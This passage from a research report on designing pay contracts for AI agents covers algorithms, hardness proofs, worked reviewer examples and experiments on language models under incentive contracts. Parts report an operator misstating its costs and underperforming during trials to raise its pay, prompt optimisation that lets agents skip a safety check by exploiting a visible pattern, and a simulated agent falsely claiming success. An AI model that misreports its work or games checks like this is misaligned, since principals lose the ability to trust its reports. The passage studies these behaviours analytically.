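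For twenty steps and an error of 10%, the grid has at most 58 points for each of the twenty guesses. That makes about 1,160 best responses, compared with more than a million sets of steps.

Earlier methods set the range by guessing the cost of a single step. That fails when steps raise each other's costs. For example, three steps that cost 0.01 each alone might cost 0.5 together. The new algorithm sets the range using only rewards, so it works for any costs. However, the paper shows that for jobs with additive rewards and rising costs, reducing the error to the order of 1/2ⁿ again requires exponentially many queries. With twenty steps, that error is roughly a millionth of the principal's payoff.

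Capping the operator's share doesn't prevent efficient approximation either. Feldman and colleagues prove that with one operator and demand queries, there is an FPTAS under any budget, so their impossibility result for budgets applies only to teams.

Best responses can even reveal an exact optimum that value queries would miss. Take a job with twenty steps that cost 0.075 each. Each of the first nine steps completed adds 0.1 to the success probability, any ten give 0.95, and eleven or more give 1, but there may be one special group of ten that gives 0.999. The principal should offer a share of 0.758 and earn 0.242 if that group exists, and otherwise offer 0.75 and earn 0.225. A principal with value queries might have to check most of the 184,756 groups of ten to find out. But at a share of 0.76, an operator takes the special group if it exists and nine steps if it doesn't, so a single best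 response shows the principal which share to offer.

For some jobs, the principal can work out the best responses itself from value queries. *Combinatorial Contracts Through Demand Types* (2026) classifies success functions by how the best set of steps can change when prices move slightly. With gross substitutes, such a move can add a step, remove one or swap one for another. If the list of possible changes is short and easy to compute, an algorithm can find the best set in polynomial time. It starts at prices so high that the best choice is to do nothing, then moves towards the target prices and updates the set along the way. One class this covers is gross substitutes and complements, in which steps are substitutes within each of two groups and complements across them. A choice among several models that write patches and several that test them could have this form.

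### Information that computation can't replace

All these methods need values of the success function, which a faster computer doesn't provide. To learn how often a patch works when the operator skips the review, a firm has to run the agent without the review or find records from someone who did.

Finding the best share may also take many runs. In the two-step job, the best share depends on whether B succeeds with probability 0.683 or 0.703. A firm would need about 8,000 runs to measure that probability with a typical error of half a percentage point. Halving the difference between the two probabilities would quadruple the number of runs. In the large jobs from the proof, the bonus is exponentially small, so even one value query would take an exponential number of runs.

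Computing power can produce some of this information when the principal can rehearse the job. A software firm can run a coding agent on a thousand old bugs overnight and count the patches that pass. But the rehearsals only show whether a patch passes the tests, and old bugs may be easier than new ones. A marketing campaign or a merger review usually can't be rehearsed this way. A language model could predict the probabilities from similar jobs, but the principal couldn't check those guesses without doing the work.

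### The operator's own answers

If the operator could always find its best response, as the theory assumes, the principal could ask what the operator would do at each of 1,160 shares and use the answers in place of its own computation.

But the answers affect what the operator gets paid. In the three-step job, if a success is worth $1,000 and the documentation search costs the operator $100, the best share is 0.5. The principal keeps $250 on average and the operator makes $50. If the operator says the search costs $119, it appears to need a share of 0.119/0.2 = 0.595. The principal would still agree, because it would keep $202.50, slightly more than the $200 it could earn by paying for the tests alone. The operator's profit would rise to $97.50.

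A trial might not expose the lie. At a share of 0.55, an honest operator would search the documentation because it gains $10 by doing so. A dishonest one could refuse to search, losing $10 on each trial job but making an extra $47.50 on each later one. Lying is profitable if there are fewer than 4.75 trial jobs for every later job.

The principal can trust the responses more when the party providing them can't affect its own future pay. A platform with thousands of small operators could offer them different shares at random, and no single operator would gain much by refusing work. Or the firm could run the same model itself and estimate the operator's costs from token prices, which are often public. This copy has no stake in the payment, but it only predicts what the operator will do, and the operator may use different instructions, tools or spending limits.

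### Margins for operators that make mistakes

The best contracts lie exactly at critical values, so even a tiny mistake by the operator can be expensive. In the three-step job, if the operator skips the documentation search at a share of 0.5, it costs the principal $100.

Raising the share to 0.55 makes the search worth $10 to the operator and costs the principal $25. The raise is worthwhile for the principal if the operator would otherwise skip the search more than a quarter of the time. A share of 0.51 costs the principal only $5, but the operator then gains just $2 from the search and might not notice the gain.

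A simple rule connects the size of the margin to the size of the mistake. Suppose the operator can fall short of its best payoff by up to τ, and the principal offers m more than the critical value for a set S. At the critical value, no other set T was better for the operator than S. The extra share adds m(f(S) − f(T)) to the advantage of S. An operator that overlooks at most τ will therefore choose T only if its success probability is at least

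f(S) − τ/m.

In the example, a $10 mistake corresponds to τ = 0.01 and the margin is m = 0.05, so the success probability can fall by at most 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.3. It falls by this full amount if the operator skips the search. The operator does the search if its mistakes are always smaller than $10.

Large mistakes by the operator can change which steps are worth paying for. If the operator might overlook gains of up to $33, the principal would need to offer a share of about 0.67 to be sure the operator does the search, and would keep about $167. It could keep the same amount by offering 0.44 and getting only the tests. If the operator might overlook even larger gains, the principal does better to give up on the search.

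The same trade-off appears in the guarantee for the grid algorithm. If responses can be off by up to τ, *Approximating Combinatorial Contracts with Arbitrary Costs* guarantees the principal a fraction 1 − ε of the optimum, minus 3τ/ε. The error is divided by ε because a finer grid, which has a smaller ε, leaves smaller margins. With an optimum of $250 and ε = 0.1, errors of up to $1 reduce the guarantee from $225 to $195, and errors of up to $10 eliminate it. A principal who hires a careless operator should therefore choose a coarser grid.

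### Operators with a deadline

*An Algorithm-to-Contract Framework without Demand Queries* (Doron-Arad, Shachnai and colleagues, 2025) studies an operator with a fixed amount of time. Each step takes some of that time, has a cost and adds a fixed amount to the reward. Choosing the most profitable steps that fit is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. A demand query returns the solution to this problem, so an algorithm that may use demand queries doesn't have to compute it. We then can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from the contract and how much from planning the work.

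A deadline also makes steps interact. Suppose an operator has ten minutes. A rewrite takes six minutes and adds 0.5 to the success probability, while two smaller fixes take five minutes each and add 0.3 each. If the rewrite is already available, making one small fix available too leaves the best result at 0.5, because doing both would take eleven minutes. Making the second fix available raises the best result to 0.6. The second fix adds more than the first, so the success function is not submodular, although it is XOS.

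Doron-Arad and colleagues look for an algorithm that returns both a share and a recommended set of steps. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always return a set that is exactly best for the operator while guaranteeing the principal any fixed fraction of its optimum. The same is true of guaranteeing the principal its exact optimum and the operator any fixed fraction of its best payoff. Part of this difficulty comes from having to name the operator's exact best response, which a principal who only offers a share doesn't need to do.

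They therefore allow a small loss on both sides. The principal gets at least a 1 − ε fraction of its optimum, and the recommended steps give the operator at least a 1 − ε fraction of the most it could earn at that share.

Approximately maximizing the operator's payoff isn't enough to protect the principal's. Suppose the operator receives half the value of the work, and that careful work is worth $1,000 and costs the operator $400, while quick work is worth $200 and costs $1. The operator earns $100 from careful work and $99 from quick work, so both are within 1% of its best payoff. The principal keeps $500 from careful work but only $100 from quick work. An algorithm that approximates only the operator's best payoff might recommend the quick work.

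The framework handles this in two phases. The local phase takes one share and a target for the principal and searches for steps that come close to both the target and the operator's best payoff. The global phase repeats this for a polynomial number of shares and targets and keeps the best result.

With one deadline, the method gives an FPTAS. With two or more limits, such as time and memory, approximation within any fixed ε still takes polynomial time, but the running time can grow very steeply as ε shrinks. The method can also pair sub-tasks with models under a deadline. In each case, the guarantee matches the best one known for planning the same work without a contract, so hidden action makes approximation almost no harder. The framework can't give such guarantees for submodular functions in general, because a polynomial-time local phase isn't possible for them.

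The guarantee also depends on the operator accepting the recommendation. In the example, the operator would have to be willing to forgo up to $1 by following the recommended steps instead of a slightly better alternative. This is more plausible than the tolerance assumed in the earlier results on many-part jobs, because finding a better alternative takes computation. But standard software easily solves knapsack problems of ordinary size. An operator that solves one exactly may find that the quick version earns it a little more, and the principal could then lose most of its payoff. Setting the operator's share slightly above the minimum would be safer than relying on its goodwill.

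Teams in which each agent only decides whether to work avoid this problem, because comparing two options is computationally easy. When contributions are additive and the team's total size is limited, Doron-Arad and colleagues give an FPTAS whose contract leads to an exact equilibrium.

### Operators that learn from past pay

An operator might also choose its steps from experience instead of reading the terms. Suppose it does whatever would have earned the most on average over all its past jobs. It then responds to the average share it has been offered so far, so it reacts late when the share changes, and a principal can exploit that delay.

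In the three-step job, the principal could pay a share of 0.8 for 100 jobs and then nothing. During the first 100 jobs, the operator does all three steps and the principal keeps $200 on each job. When the pay stops, the operator drops the review at once. It keeps running the tests and searching the documentation for about 60 jobs, until the average share falls below 0.5, and then runs only the tests for another 80. Over the 240 jobs, the operator makes no profit, and the principal keeps about $74,000, compared with $60,000 from the best fixed share.

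An operator that read the new terms would stop work immediately, so this is mainly a risk for automatic systems that adjust their steps based on payment records. Most operators would also refuse to work for that principal again.

The same delay can mislead an honest principal that tries different shares to find the best one. Suppose it pays 0.8 for 100 jobs and then 0.4 for another 100. The average share stays above 0.5 throughout the second trial, so the operator keeps searching the documentation and the principal earns $300 per job. The principal would conclude that 0.4 is better than 0.5. But if it kept paying 0.4, the operator would stop searching after about 300 jobs at that share, and the principal would then earn only $180 per job.

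## Calculated examples: how ordinary delegated work compares with the hard cases

The hardness proofs use jobs designed to be difficult, and a firm that hires AI agents may never encounter anything like them. Code review is a useful comparison because it is common and its best contract can be found with a few lines of arithmetic. The reviewer calculations below are original to this report.

### Identical reviewers

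Suppose a patch contains one fault, and catching it is worth 1 to the principal. Several operators each offer an AI reviewer that catches the fault with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and costs 0.02 to run. The job succeeds if at least one reviewer catches the fault, so m reviewers succeed with probability 1 − 0.5ᵐ.

A reviewer makes a difference only if it catches the fault and all the others miss it, which has probability 0.5ᵐ. It therefore needs a share of 0.02/0.5ᵐ. This share doubles with each extra reviewer, and the principal has to pay every reviewer the higher share.

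| Reviewers | Success probability | Share for each | Principal's payoff | Payoff if the principal could see the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.04 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.08 | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.16 | 0.455 | 0.815 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.32 | −0.263 | 0.858 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.64 | −2.131 | 0.869 |

The principal hires two reviewers and keeps 0.63. If it could see who worked, it would hire five, pay only their costs and keep about 0.869. It would not hire a sixth, who would add less than they cost. Of the 0.239 difference, 0.159 is the value lost by not hiring the other three reviewers, and 0.08 is profit for the two it hires. A faster computer would not recover any of this, but the principal could afford to pay up to 0.239 per job for a reliable way to check that the reviewers had done the work.

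The principal could also hire one operator to run several reviews. Giving that operator a share of 0.16 would get three reviews done and leave the principal 0.735, provided repeated reviews by one operator are as independent as reviews by separate operators.

The best team grows with the value of the job. If each review costs $20, the principal should hire a second reviewer when catching the fault is worth at least $400, a third at $2,400, a fourth at $12,480 and a fifth at $60,800. If the principal could see the reviewers' effort, the fifth would be worth hiring at only $640. *Combinatorial agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) proves that the best team always grows one agent at a time when the agents are identical and any one of them can complete the job. When the job needs every agent, the principal should hire nobody below a certain value and everybody above it.

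They also compare what the principal earns when effort is visible with what the principal earns when it is hidden. When agents can replace each other, the ratio of the first payoff to the second is at most proportional to the number of agents. When agents depend on each other, the ratio has no upper limit, so monitoring can be especially valuable.

### Reviewers with different costs and skills

Now suppose that reviewer i catches the fault with probability qᵢ and costs cᵢ. Write P for the probability that the whole team misses it. Reviewer i makes the difference with probability qᵢP/(1 − qᵢ), and dividing its cost by this gives its share. The principal earns

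(1 − A/P)(1 − P),

where A is the sum of cᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/qᵢ over the team. Adding a reviewer lowers P, which makes success more likely but raises everyone's share.

For example, a careful reviewer catches 70% of faults at a cost of 0.10, a standard one catches 60% at 0.03, and a quick one catches 40% at 0.01.

| Team | Success probability | Total of the shares | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.70 | 0.143 | 0.600 |
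| Standard | 0.60 | 0.050 | 0.570 |
| Quick | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.390 |
| Standard and quick | 0.76 | 0.146 | 0.649 |
| Careful and quick | 0.82 | 0.321 | 0.556 |
| Careful and standard | 0.88 | 0.524 | 0.419 |
| All three | 0.93 | 1.081 | −0.075 |

A principal that hired the best single reviewer and then considered adding another would hire the careful one and stop, because adding either of the others would lower its payoff. Its payoff would be 0.600, which is 92% of the optimum.

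NP-hardness first appears with many reviewers, because the principal must then find a team with a low A and a miss probability near the right level, which resembles the knapsack problem. *Computing an Optimal Contract in Simple Technologies* (Emek and Feldman, 2007) covers a more general version, in which an agent may succeed at its own task even without effort. It proves that finding the best team is NP-hard when one success is enough, but also gives an FPTAS. Babaioff and colleagues report that when agents differ, the best team can change exponentially many times as the job's value rises, whereas it changes at most once per agent if the principal can see their effort.

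The formula suggests why near-optimal teams are easy to find. For any given P, the principal wants the lowest A. A computer can round each reviewer's effect on the logarithm of P to the nearest 0.0001 and, for each possible total, keep the team with the lowest A. Suppose each of forty reviewers adds at least 0.015 to A. A team is profitable only if P exceeds A, so the computer can ignore totals below −4.2. That leaves about 42,000 totals to check for each reviewer, or 1.7 million steps in all, instead of about a trillion teams. The rounding lowers the principal's profit by at most 0.004.

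### What makes the hard cases hard

Several proofs rely on one good team hidden among a huge number of others. In the hidden-team proof by Dütting and colleagues, a job with 100 agents has a hidden team of twenty, and any group containing at most ten of the hidden members performs exactly like every other group of its size. About one random team of twenty in 12,500 contains more than ten hidden members, so a computer with a formula for the success probability would soon find one. With 1,000 agents and a hidden team of 200, about one random team of 200 in 10²⁸ contains more than half of the hidden members.

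A principal that has to run the agents would struggle even with 100. In a team of twenty with eleven hidden members, removing one of the other nine lowers the success probability by about 0.0003 more than it would in an ordinary team. The principal would need more than 200,000 runs just to make the typical measurement error that small.

The good agents in Ezra and colleagues' XOS proof are even harder to detect. Among a million agents, 100 are good, but any group of up to 100 agents with at most ten good ones succeeds no more often than a single agent. Real AI agents are rarely this hard to tell apart. A firm can often find out which model an agent runs, test the agent by itself and look at its past work. An agent that improves a team will also usually achieve something on its own.

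Other proofs need very precise numbers. *The Query Complexity of Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) uses costs that double with each step. If the cheapest step costs one cent, the twentieth costs $5,243 and the fortieth about $5.5 billion. In Salim and Khatoonabadi's logs, by comparison, code review used about seven times as many tokens as writing the first version of the code.

The PARTITION proof for additive teams also depends on reaching an exact total, but missing it by one percentage point costs the principal only ten cents on a $1,000 job. A firm that has estimated its agents' success rates from a few hundred runs knows them to about two digits, so it couldn't tell the exact optimum from nearby alternatives.

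Equal costs are more realistic. In the hard team jobs with a hidden group, every agent costs the same, so the principal can't use cost to choose between them. Operators that run the same model at the same token prices would also have similar costs. But equal costs only cause difficulty when the agents contribute differently. If their contributions are identical too, the principal only has to choose how many to hire.

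The proofs also let the number of agents or steps grow without limit, but at ordinary sizes a computer that knows the success function can often check every set.

| Agents or steps | Possible sets | Time at a million sets per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about a second |
| 40 | about 10¹² | about 13 days |
| 60 | about 10¹⁸ | about 37,000 years |

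When good teams are small, the principal doesn't have to check every possible set of agents. In the first example, four identical reviewers would need more than the whole reward, so the principal never has to consider teams of more than three. With 1,000 reviewers of slightly different skill and the same limit, it would have about 167 million teams to compare, which would take less than three minutes.

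### Thousands of specialists

The hard cases are more plausible in a large market of narrow specialists. Suppose 1,000 agents each catch 5% of the possible faults at the same cost, and the best team has about twenty members. There are more than 10⁴¹ teams of that size, and each team's value depends on how much the faults its members catch overlap.

This is the covering problem that Ezra and colleagues use in their proof for submodular teams. If twenty agents fit together without overlap, each costs 0.00125 and needs a share of 0.025, so the principal keeps 0.5. In the proof's bad case, the principal earns less than 0.35 from any team. This difference is much larger than with the hidden team, where finding the right agents raises the payoff by less than 5%.

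Lack of information might not be the main obstacle here. If all the agents review the same 1,000 patches with known faults, the principal can record which faults each agent catches and calculate how often any team would have succeeded. For 1,000 agents, that takes a million runs, and no team has to be tested separately. The method relies on reviewers not changing each other's input. If one agent writes the patch and another reviews it, the reviewer's results depend on who wrote the patch, so the method wouldn't work.

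Even with those records, the principal would still face the covering problem. In practice, specialists often have labels such as security or accessibility, and hiring one agent for each type of fault would avoid most of the overlap. The problem is most likely to be hard when the labels are unreliable, for instance because sellers have adapted hundreds of agents from the same model and nobody has recorded which faults they share.

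### Guarantees and measurement errors

An algorithm can do much better than its worst-case guarantee. The team algorithm by Dütting and colleagues guarantees only about 1/258 of the optimum, or 1/128 in its simplified version. In the job with identical reviewers, the full algorithm would hire one reviewer and earn 0.48, or 76% of the optimum. It looks for a larger team only when it estimates that the best team succeeds more than 32 times as often as the best single agent, which can't be true here because one reviewer already succeeds half the time. Comparing teams of one, two and three directly would earn more.

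Worst-case analysis can also make a problem look easier than it is, because the theory assumes that value queries return exact probabilities. In the same job, suppose the principal has tested each reviewer on 100 faults and believes that each catches half. Such a test is typically off by five percentage points. The principal offers each of two reviewers a share of 0.08, but each really catches 45%. Each then adds only 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 to the team and needs a share of 0.0808. One of them stops working, and the principal earns 0.378 instead of the 0.585 it could have earned with the right shares.

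The same thing happens if the reviewers are better than expected. With a catch rate of 55%, each reviewer again adds 0.2475, because the other leaves fewer faults to catch. In both cases the principal loses about a third of what it could have earned, compared with the 8% it lost by adding reviewers one at a time in the example with three different reviewers.

The principal can guard against this error while giving up little. A share of 0.09 for each reviewer keeps both working as long as their catch rate is between one third and two thirds. If the rate is one half, the principal keeps 0.615 instead of 0.63.

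That margin isn't enough if the reviewers miss the same faults, as two copies of one model probably would. Suppose each still catches half of all faults, but 20% of faults are invisible to both. Together they catch 68.75%, so each adds 0.1875 and needs a share of about 0.107 to keep working. If the principal pays each a share of 0.09, one stops working and the principal keeps 0.41, less than the 0.48 it could have earned by hiring only one. With the right shares, the principal would keep 0.541, so two reviewers would still be better than one. The principal can't detect this overlap from each reviewer's average catch rate and has to compare which faults they catch.

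### An auction that depended on NP-hard checks

These examples are small, and nobody knows how typical they are. Researchers could measure how often randomly generated contract problems are hard, or they could use smoothed analysis, which makes small random changes to the hard cases to see whether they stay hard. A limited search found no average-case, smoothed or numerical studies of combinatorial contracts. The best comparison may come from another area of economics, where a government agency had to solve NP-hard problems many times during an auction.

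*Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation* (Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal, 2017) describes the US Federal Communications Commission's "incentive auction" as the first to move radio frequencies from one kind of use to another. Between March 2016 and April 2017, the commission paid television stations $10.05 billion to give up or exchange their broadcast rights, and sold wireless internet licences for $19.8 billion. It made each station a series of falling offers, and had to find a channel in the smaller television band for any station that refused to sell.

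Before lowering an offer, the auction software had to check whether the station could still fit into that band without interference. The check involved giving different channels to stations that would otherwise interfere with each other, which is a version of the NP-hard graph colouring problem. If the software couldn't find an answer in time, it treated the station as not fitting and stopped lowering the offer. A timeout could therefore make the commission pay more than necessary, but it couldn't leave a station without a channel.

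The commission used a solver customised for these checks. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues later simulated the auction in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design* to see how much the customisation mattered. They drew many sets of station values from two models and ran the auction on each set with different solvers and rules. With the best off-the-shelf solver instead of the custom one, average payments to stations and the total value of the stations taken off the air could both have been over 20% higher.

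They also tested the economic design. The commission needed to clear only UHF channels, but it also bought rights from VHF stations so that UHF stations could move into the VHF band. Leaving out the VHF band could have raised costs by 20–30%. Better computation was therefore worth about as much as the major design decision to include VHF stations.

The auction shows that people can run a large market that depends on NP-hard problems, if they study the problems they actually have and make failures safe. A similar simulation for AI contracts could compare simple payment rules with the best contract for each recorded job.

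But contract design lacks some of the auction's advantages. The commission had explicit rules about which stations would interfere with each other, whereas a firm has to estimate its agents' success probabilities. It is also easy to check that a channel assignment works, but hard to check that no other contract would earn more. Leyton-Brown and colleagues note that customising the solver took considerable effort. That effort was worthwhile for an auction with payments of $10 billion, but few firms could justify it for a single job, though a platform that arranges millions of similar jobs might.

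## Experiments with language models working under contracts

The theorems and calculated examples assume that an agent always chooses its best response. A few researchers have begun to test this with language models and learning algorithms. The jobs in their experiments are much simpler than those in the hardness proofs, but some agents already behave differently from the agent in the theory.

### A choice of model and token budget

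In the setup that Sreenivas and Larson study, the operator's hidden choice is a model and a token budget, and its pay is a fixed share of the value of its answers. More tokens make a correct answer more likely, but the improvement levels off. With a budget of x tokens per question, the model's accuracy is

M(1 − e^(−k(x − b))),

where M is the highest accuracy it can reach, k determines how quickly it gets there, and b is the number of tokens it uses before any answers arrive. With fewer than b tokens, accuracy is zero.

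They fitted this curve to six small models on 2,962 mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark and 12,032 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The fit is close in every case. On MATH, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.2 levels off at 50% for the one-billion-parameter version and 82% for the three-billion-parameter version. Doubling the budget from 500 to 1,000 tokens adds about 7 percentage points for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one. An answer counted as correct at a given budget if the model had finished it correctly within that budget, so measured accuracy could never fall as the budget rose. The experiment therefore can't show whether extra computation sometimes lowers accuracy.

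The operator buys tokens until the next one would cost more than it adds to the operator's pay. In the experiment, each percentage point of accuracy is worth 1 to the principal, and a token costs 0.005 on the smaller Llama and 0.02 on the larger one. The fitted curves give these results at a share of 0.367.

| Model | Tokens | Accuracy | Operator's payoff | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
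| Llama 1B | 695 | 47.4% | 13.9 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3B | 592 | 70.5% | 14.0 | 44.6 |

At a share of 0.367, the two models earn the operator almost the same amount, so this is a critical value. The operator uses the smaller model at lower shares and the larger one at higher shares. A share of 0.367 is also best for the principal, who could keep at most about 37 if the operator used the smaller model.

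To test whether an operator would find this switching point by itself, Sreenivas and Larson used a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial and error which option earns the most. The algorithm had 42 options, each combining one of two models with one of 21 token budgets. In each of 2,000 rounds, it received a random share, picked an option and observed its earnings on 16 questions.

| Models | MATH, predicted switch | MATH, learned switch | MMLU-Pro, predicted switch | MMLU-Pro, learned switch |
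|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and 3B | 0.367 | 0.409 | 0.589 | 0.633 |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B and 7B | 0.731 | 0.817 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | 0.255 | 0.286 | 0.339 | 0.286 |
| Llama 1B and Gemma 4 E4B | 0.419 | 0.388 | 0.520 | 0.592 |

Two more pairings on MMLU-Pro came within 0.03 of the prediction. In four other cases, the theory predicted that the operator would use the same model at every share, and the algorithm did so.

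According to the fitted curves, the algorithm that switches at 0.409 loses at most about 6% of its payoff by staying with the smaller Llama too long. But a principal who offered it the predicted 0.367 would keep 30.0 instead of 44.6, while one who offered slightly more than 0.409 would keep about 42. The algorithm could hardly have been more precise, because luck on 16 questions typically changes its earnings by four or five units, while the earnings from the two models differ by about one unit just before the switch.

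A second bandit algorithm played the principal. It tried 21 different shares on the trained operator and settled close to the best one.

These results are weaker evidence than the table suggests. Sreenivas and Larson gave the operator's algorithm the share and its logarithm as inputs, because their formula for the operator's best payoff is built from those two quantities. An ordinary algorithm without these inputs showed similar trends but learned more slowly. They ran each pairing with only one random seed and, in most cases, chose the larger model's price so that a switch would occur. The algorithm also paid for its whole budget even when the model finished early, whereas a real operator pays only for the tokens it uses.

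### Language models that manage other models

Sreenivas and Larson also replaced the operator's algorithm with each of three language models, which had between 31 and 70 billion parameters. They instructed each model to maximise profit. It received the prices, the current share and the results of its last 20 decisions, then chose between the two Llama models and set a token budget.

All three managing models chose the larger Llama more often as the share rose, as the theory predicts. But two of them, Qwen and DeepSeek, also used it too often at shares where the smaller one was more profitable. All three bought fewer tokens than was best for them. At high shares, the principal would therefore get the right model but less accurate answers than the theory predicts. Sreenivas and Larson didn't charge the managing models for their own tokens, although they are far larger than the models they managed.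 With that cost included, an operator might do better to follow a fixed rule.

### Paying to help a teammate

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests a single decision with exact payoffs. Each agent has to choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only its teammate can find out which one, by making a query, and can then post a warning. But an agent that makes the query gives up the chance to answer a question of its own for a reward of 0.35.

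In the main test, a script controls the teammate, and the team succeeds only if the model makes the query. Success is worth 1 to the team, and the model receives a share α of it. If the query costs k, the model gains by making it when

α > 0.35 + k.

For example, with a query cost of 0.10, the model should answer its own question at a share of 0.40 and make the query at 0.50. The query would benefit the team in both cases.

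Malenfant varied the share and used nine query costs, for 3,015 decisions per model. Three models began to query more than half the time at a share very close to the predicted one. The average error was 0.013 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The next table shows how often they queried near the predicted share.

| Model | When it would lose 0.05 | When it would break even | When it would gain 0.05 |
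|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

The middle column concerns the rule for ties, which Nemotron almost never followed. The usual remedy is to raise the share slightly, and adding 0.05 was enough for all three models.

### Queries made at a loss

Two other models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Anthropic's Fable 5, never switched. Both made the query more than half the time at every combination of share and cost in the test. Muse made the query 23 percentage points more often at high shares than at low ones, but for Fable the difference was only about 5 points. Fable made the query in 97.9% of the decisions where it would lose by doing so.

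Opus did the same in 46.3% of such decisions, even though its switching point was accurate. It queried only 14.8% of the time when doing so would lose it 0.05, so it must have queried more than 46.3% of the time at other losses, which were presumably larger. We would expect the opposite from an agent that makes occasional mistakes, since larger losses should be easier to notice.

Both models correctly identified the action with the higher payoff every time Malenfant asked. Their written reasoning sometimes included both the loss and the judgment that protecting the teammate from the unsafe option mattered more.

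So for these two models, the best-response assumption fails even with two options and simple arithmetic. The guarantees for operators that make small mistakes don't cover this behaviour, because the models aren't overlooking a gain. The principal benefits in this game, since it gets the query for less than the theoretical minimum payment, but it would need to know which model it was dealing with to take advantage of this.

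In a team, an agent that works without enough pay can also change what the others do. In the earlier example, two agents each have a cost of 0.25 for working, and the job succeeds half the time if one works and with probability 0.75 if both do. Suppose the principal offers one of them a share of 0.5 and the other works for nothing. The paid agent's work then adds only 0.25 to the success probability, which is worth 0.125 to it, less than its cost, so it stops working. The job still succeeds half the time, and the principal pays the idle agent 0.25 on average. A principal who knew that the other agent would work unpaid would offer no pay and keep 0.5 on average.

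Fable's generosity also depended on the setting, and another of Malenfant's tests suggests the opposite conclusion about the model. In that test, two copies of Fable played the whole game, with no scripted teammate. Fable made only 55.6% of the possible queries when they were free and 5.6% when they cost 0.15, and the team never succeeded.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus were more cooperative in the full game. With equal shares, each agent does better by answering its own question once a query costs more than 0.15, but the pair does better if both query up to a cost of 0.30. At 0.30, Sol still queried 70% of the time and Opus 45.6%. The game's score is averaged over both agents, so the models may have treated the pair's result as their own goal.

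These experiments don't show that an operator would work at a loss. The payoffs were numbers in a prompt, and the models paid for nothing. An operator that saw its models making unprofitable queries could change their instructions or use a different model. The results matter more when a program passes contract terms directly to a language model and lets the model decide how much work to do.

### Success without the query

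Malenfant also let models improve their own instructions with GEPA, a method that gives a model its past attempts and their scores and has it write a better prompt. With Muse, this raised team success from 22.2% to 100%, while Muse's query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

The unsafe option in the game was always the one with the highest visible value, though the instructions didn't mention this. The rewritten prompt reflected this pattern, so the agents could avoid the unsafe option without paying to find out which one it was. When Malenfant kept the prompt fixed and changed which option was unsafe, success fell to 12.5% under one new pattern and to 0% under another.

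In contract theory terms, the rewriting gave the agent a new option that required no effort and succeeded every time. While the pattern holds, a principal who pays for results has no reason to object and could even lower the agent's share. Problems start when the jobs change, because the earlier results don't show that the agent has stopped checking. An operator paid only for successes would soon have a reason to resume making queries, but the principal would bear the first failures.

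Carroll's guarantee for fixed shares doesn't remove this risk, because it covers only the average over the jobs for which the agent chose its method and doesn't apply to a different set of jobs.

Malenfant's remedy, a training method called CREDIT, uses pairs of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, so an agent that relies on a visible pattern must fail in one of them. Prompts written this way kept the agents making queries under all three patterns. Muse and Opus then completed the sequence from query to safe choice almost every time, while three smaller open-weight models (which anyone can download) still often failed to use what they had learned. A firm could put similar pairs among its real jobs and make part of the payment depend on how the agent handles them.

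### Promising a bonus

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) tested whether telling a language model about a reward improves its performance on 60 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and answering questions from documents. Half the runs used a neutral prompt, and the other half used a prompt saying that the model's bonus and continued employment depended on success. A small model gave 54 correct answers out of 60 under the neutral prompt and 52 under the bonus prompt, a difference well within the range of chance.

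The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Almost all the failures came from the 15 scheduling tasks, so there was little room for improvement on the other tasks. The experiment also involved no real money.

Su's result need not conflict with Malenfant's finding that some models respond closely to pay. Malenfant's models chose between two actions with different payoffs, while Su's models had only one thing to do, with no easier option that a bonus could have led them to give up. Su's result suggests that mentioning rewards doesn't make a model more capable, but it is only weak evidence about what a model does when it has an easier alternative to good work.

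Su also gave the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with a larger token budget and allowed each failed answer one retry after an external check. All 60 answers were then correct under both prompts. With the neutral prompt, the improvement from 54 is larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.032), but since Su made all the changes together, we can't tell which helped.

The extra resources multiplied the cost by 4.8, assuming, as Su does, that the stronger model's tokens cost four times as much. The value per unit of cost fell from 6.64 to 1.62. Su concludes that the upgrade didn't pay for itself, but a principal usually cares more about profit than about this ratio. If a task is worth $10 and the cheap run costs 5 cents, the upgrade costs another 19 cents and adds $1 of value on average.

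Su's paper also includes a simulation of an agent working through 3,000 tasks. Paying the agent a bonus whenever it claimed success hardly changed the share of tasks it completed (54% without the bonus, 55% with it), but turned the principal's profit into a loss. This result follows directly from the formulas that determine the agent's behaviour. In the simulation without checks, a third of the agent's claims of success were false. The real models made almost no false claims, though their tasks were short and they had less to gain by lying.

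### Contracts calculated from benchmark scores

Two studies by Eden Saig and others use real data about language models to calculate which contract would make a profit-maximising operator choose a given model. No agent in either study responds to a contract.

*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* considered three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and its coding version, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The principal wants the agent to use the largest model and pays for each program that passes its tests. As with any critical value, the payment must be at least the largest model's extra cost divided by its extra pass rate, so it rises as the pass rates get closer.

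The contract for an easy set of 974 programming problems cost more than the one for a harder set of 164, because the three models had more similar pass rates on the easy problems.

The principal may also not know what the smaller models cost to run. To be safe, it has to assume that each might be as cheap as the cheapest. This assumption raised the payment by 14.9% on the easy problems and 14.7% on the hard ones.

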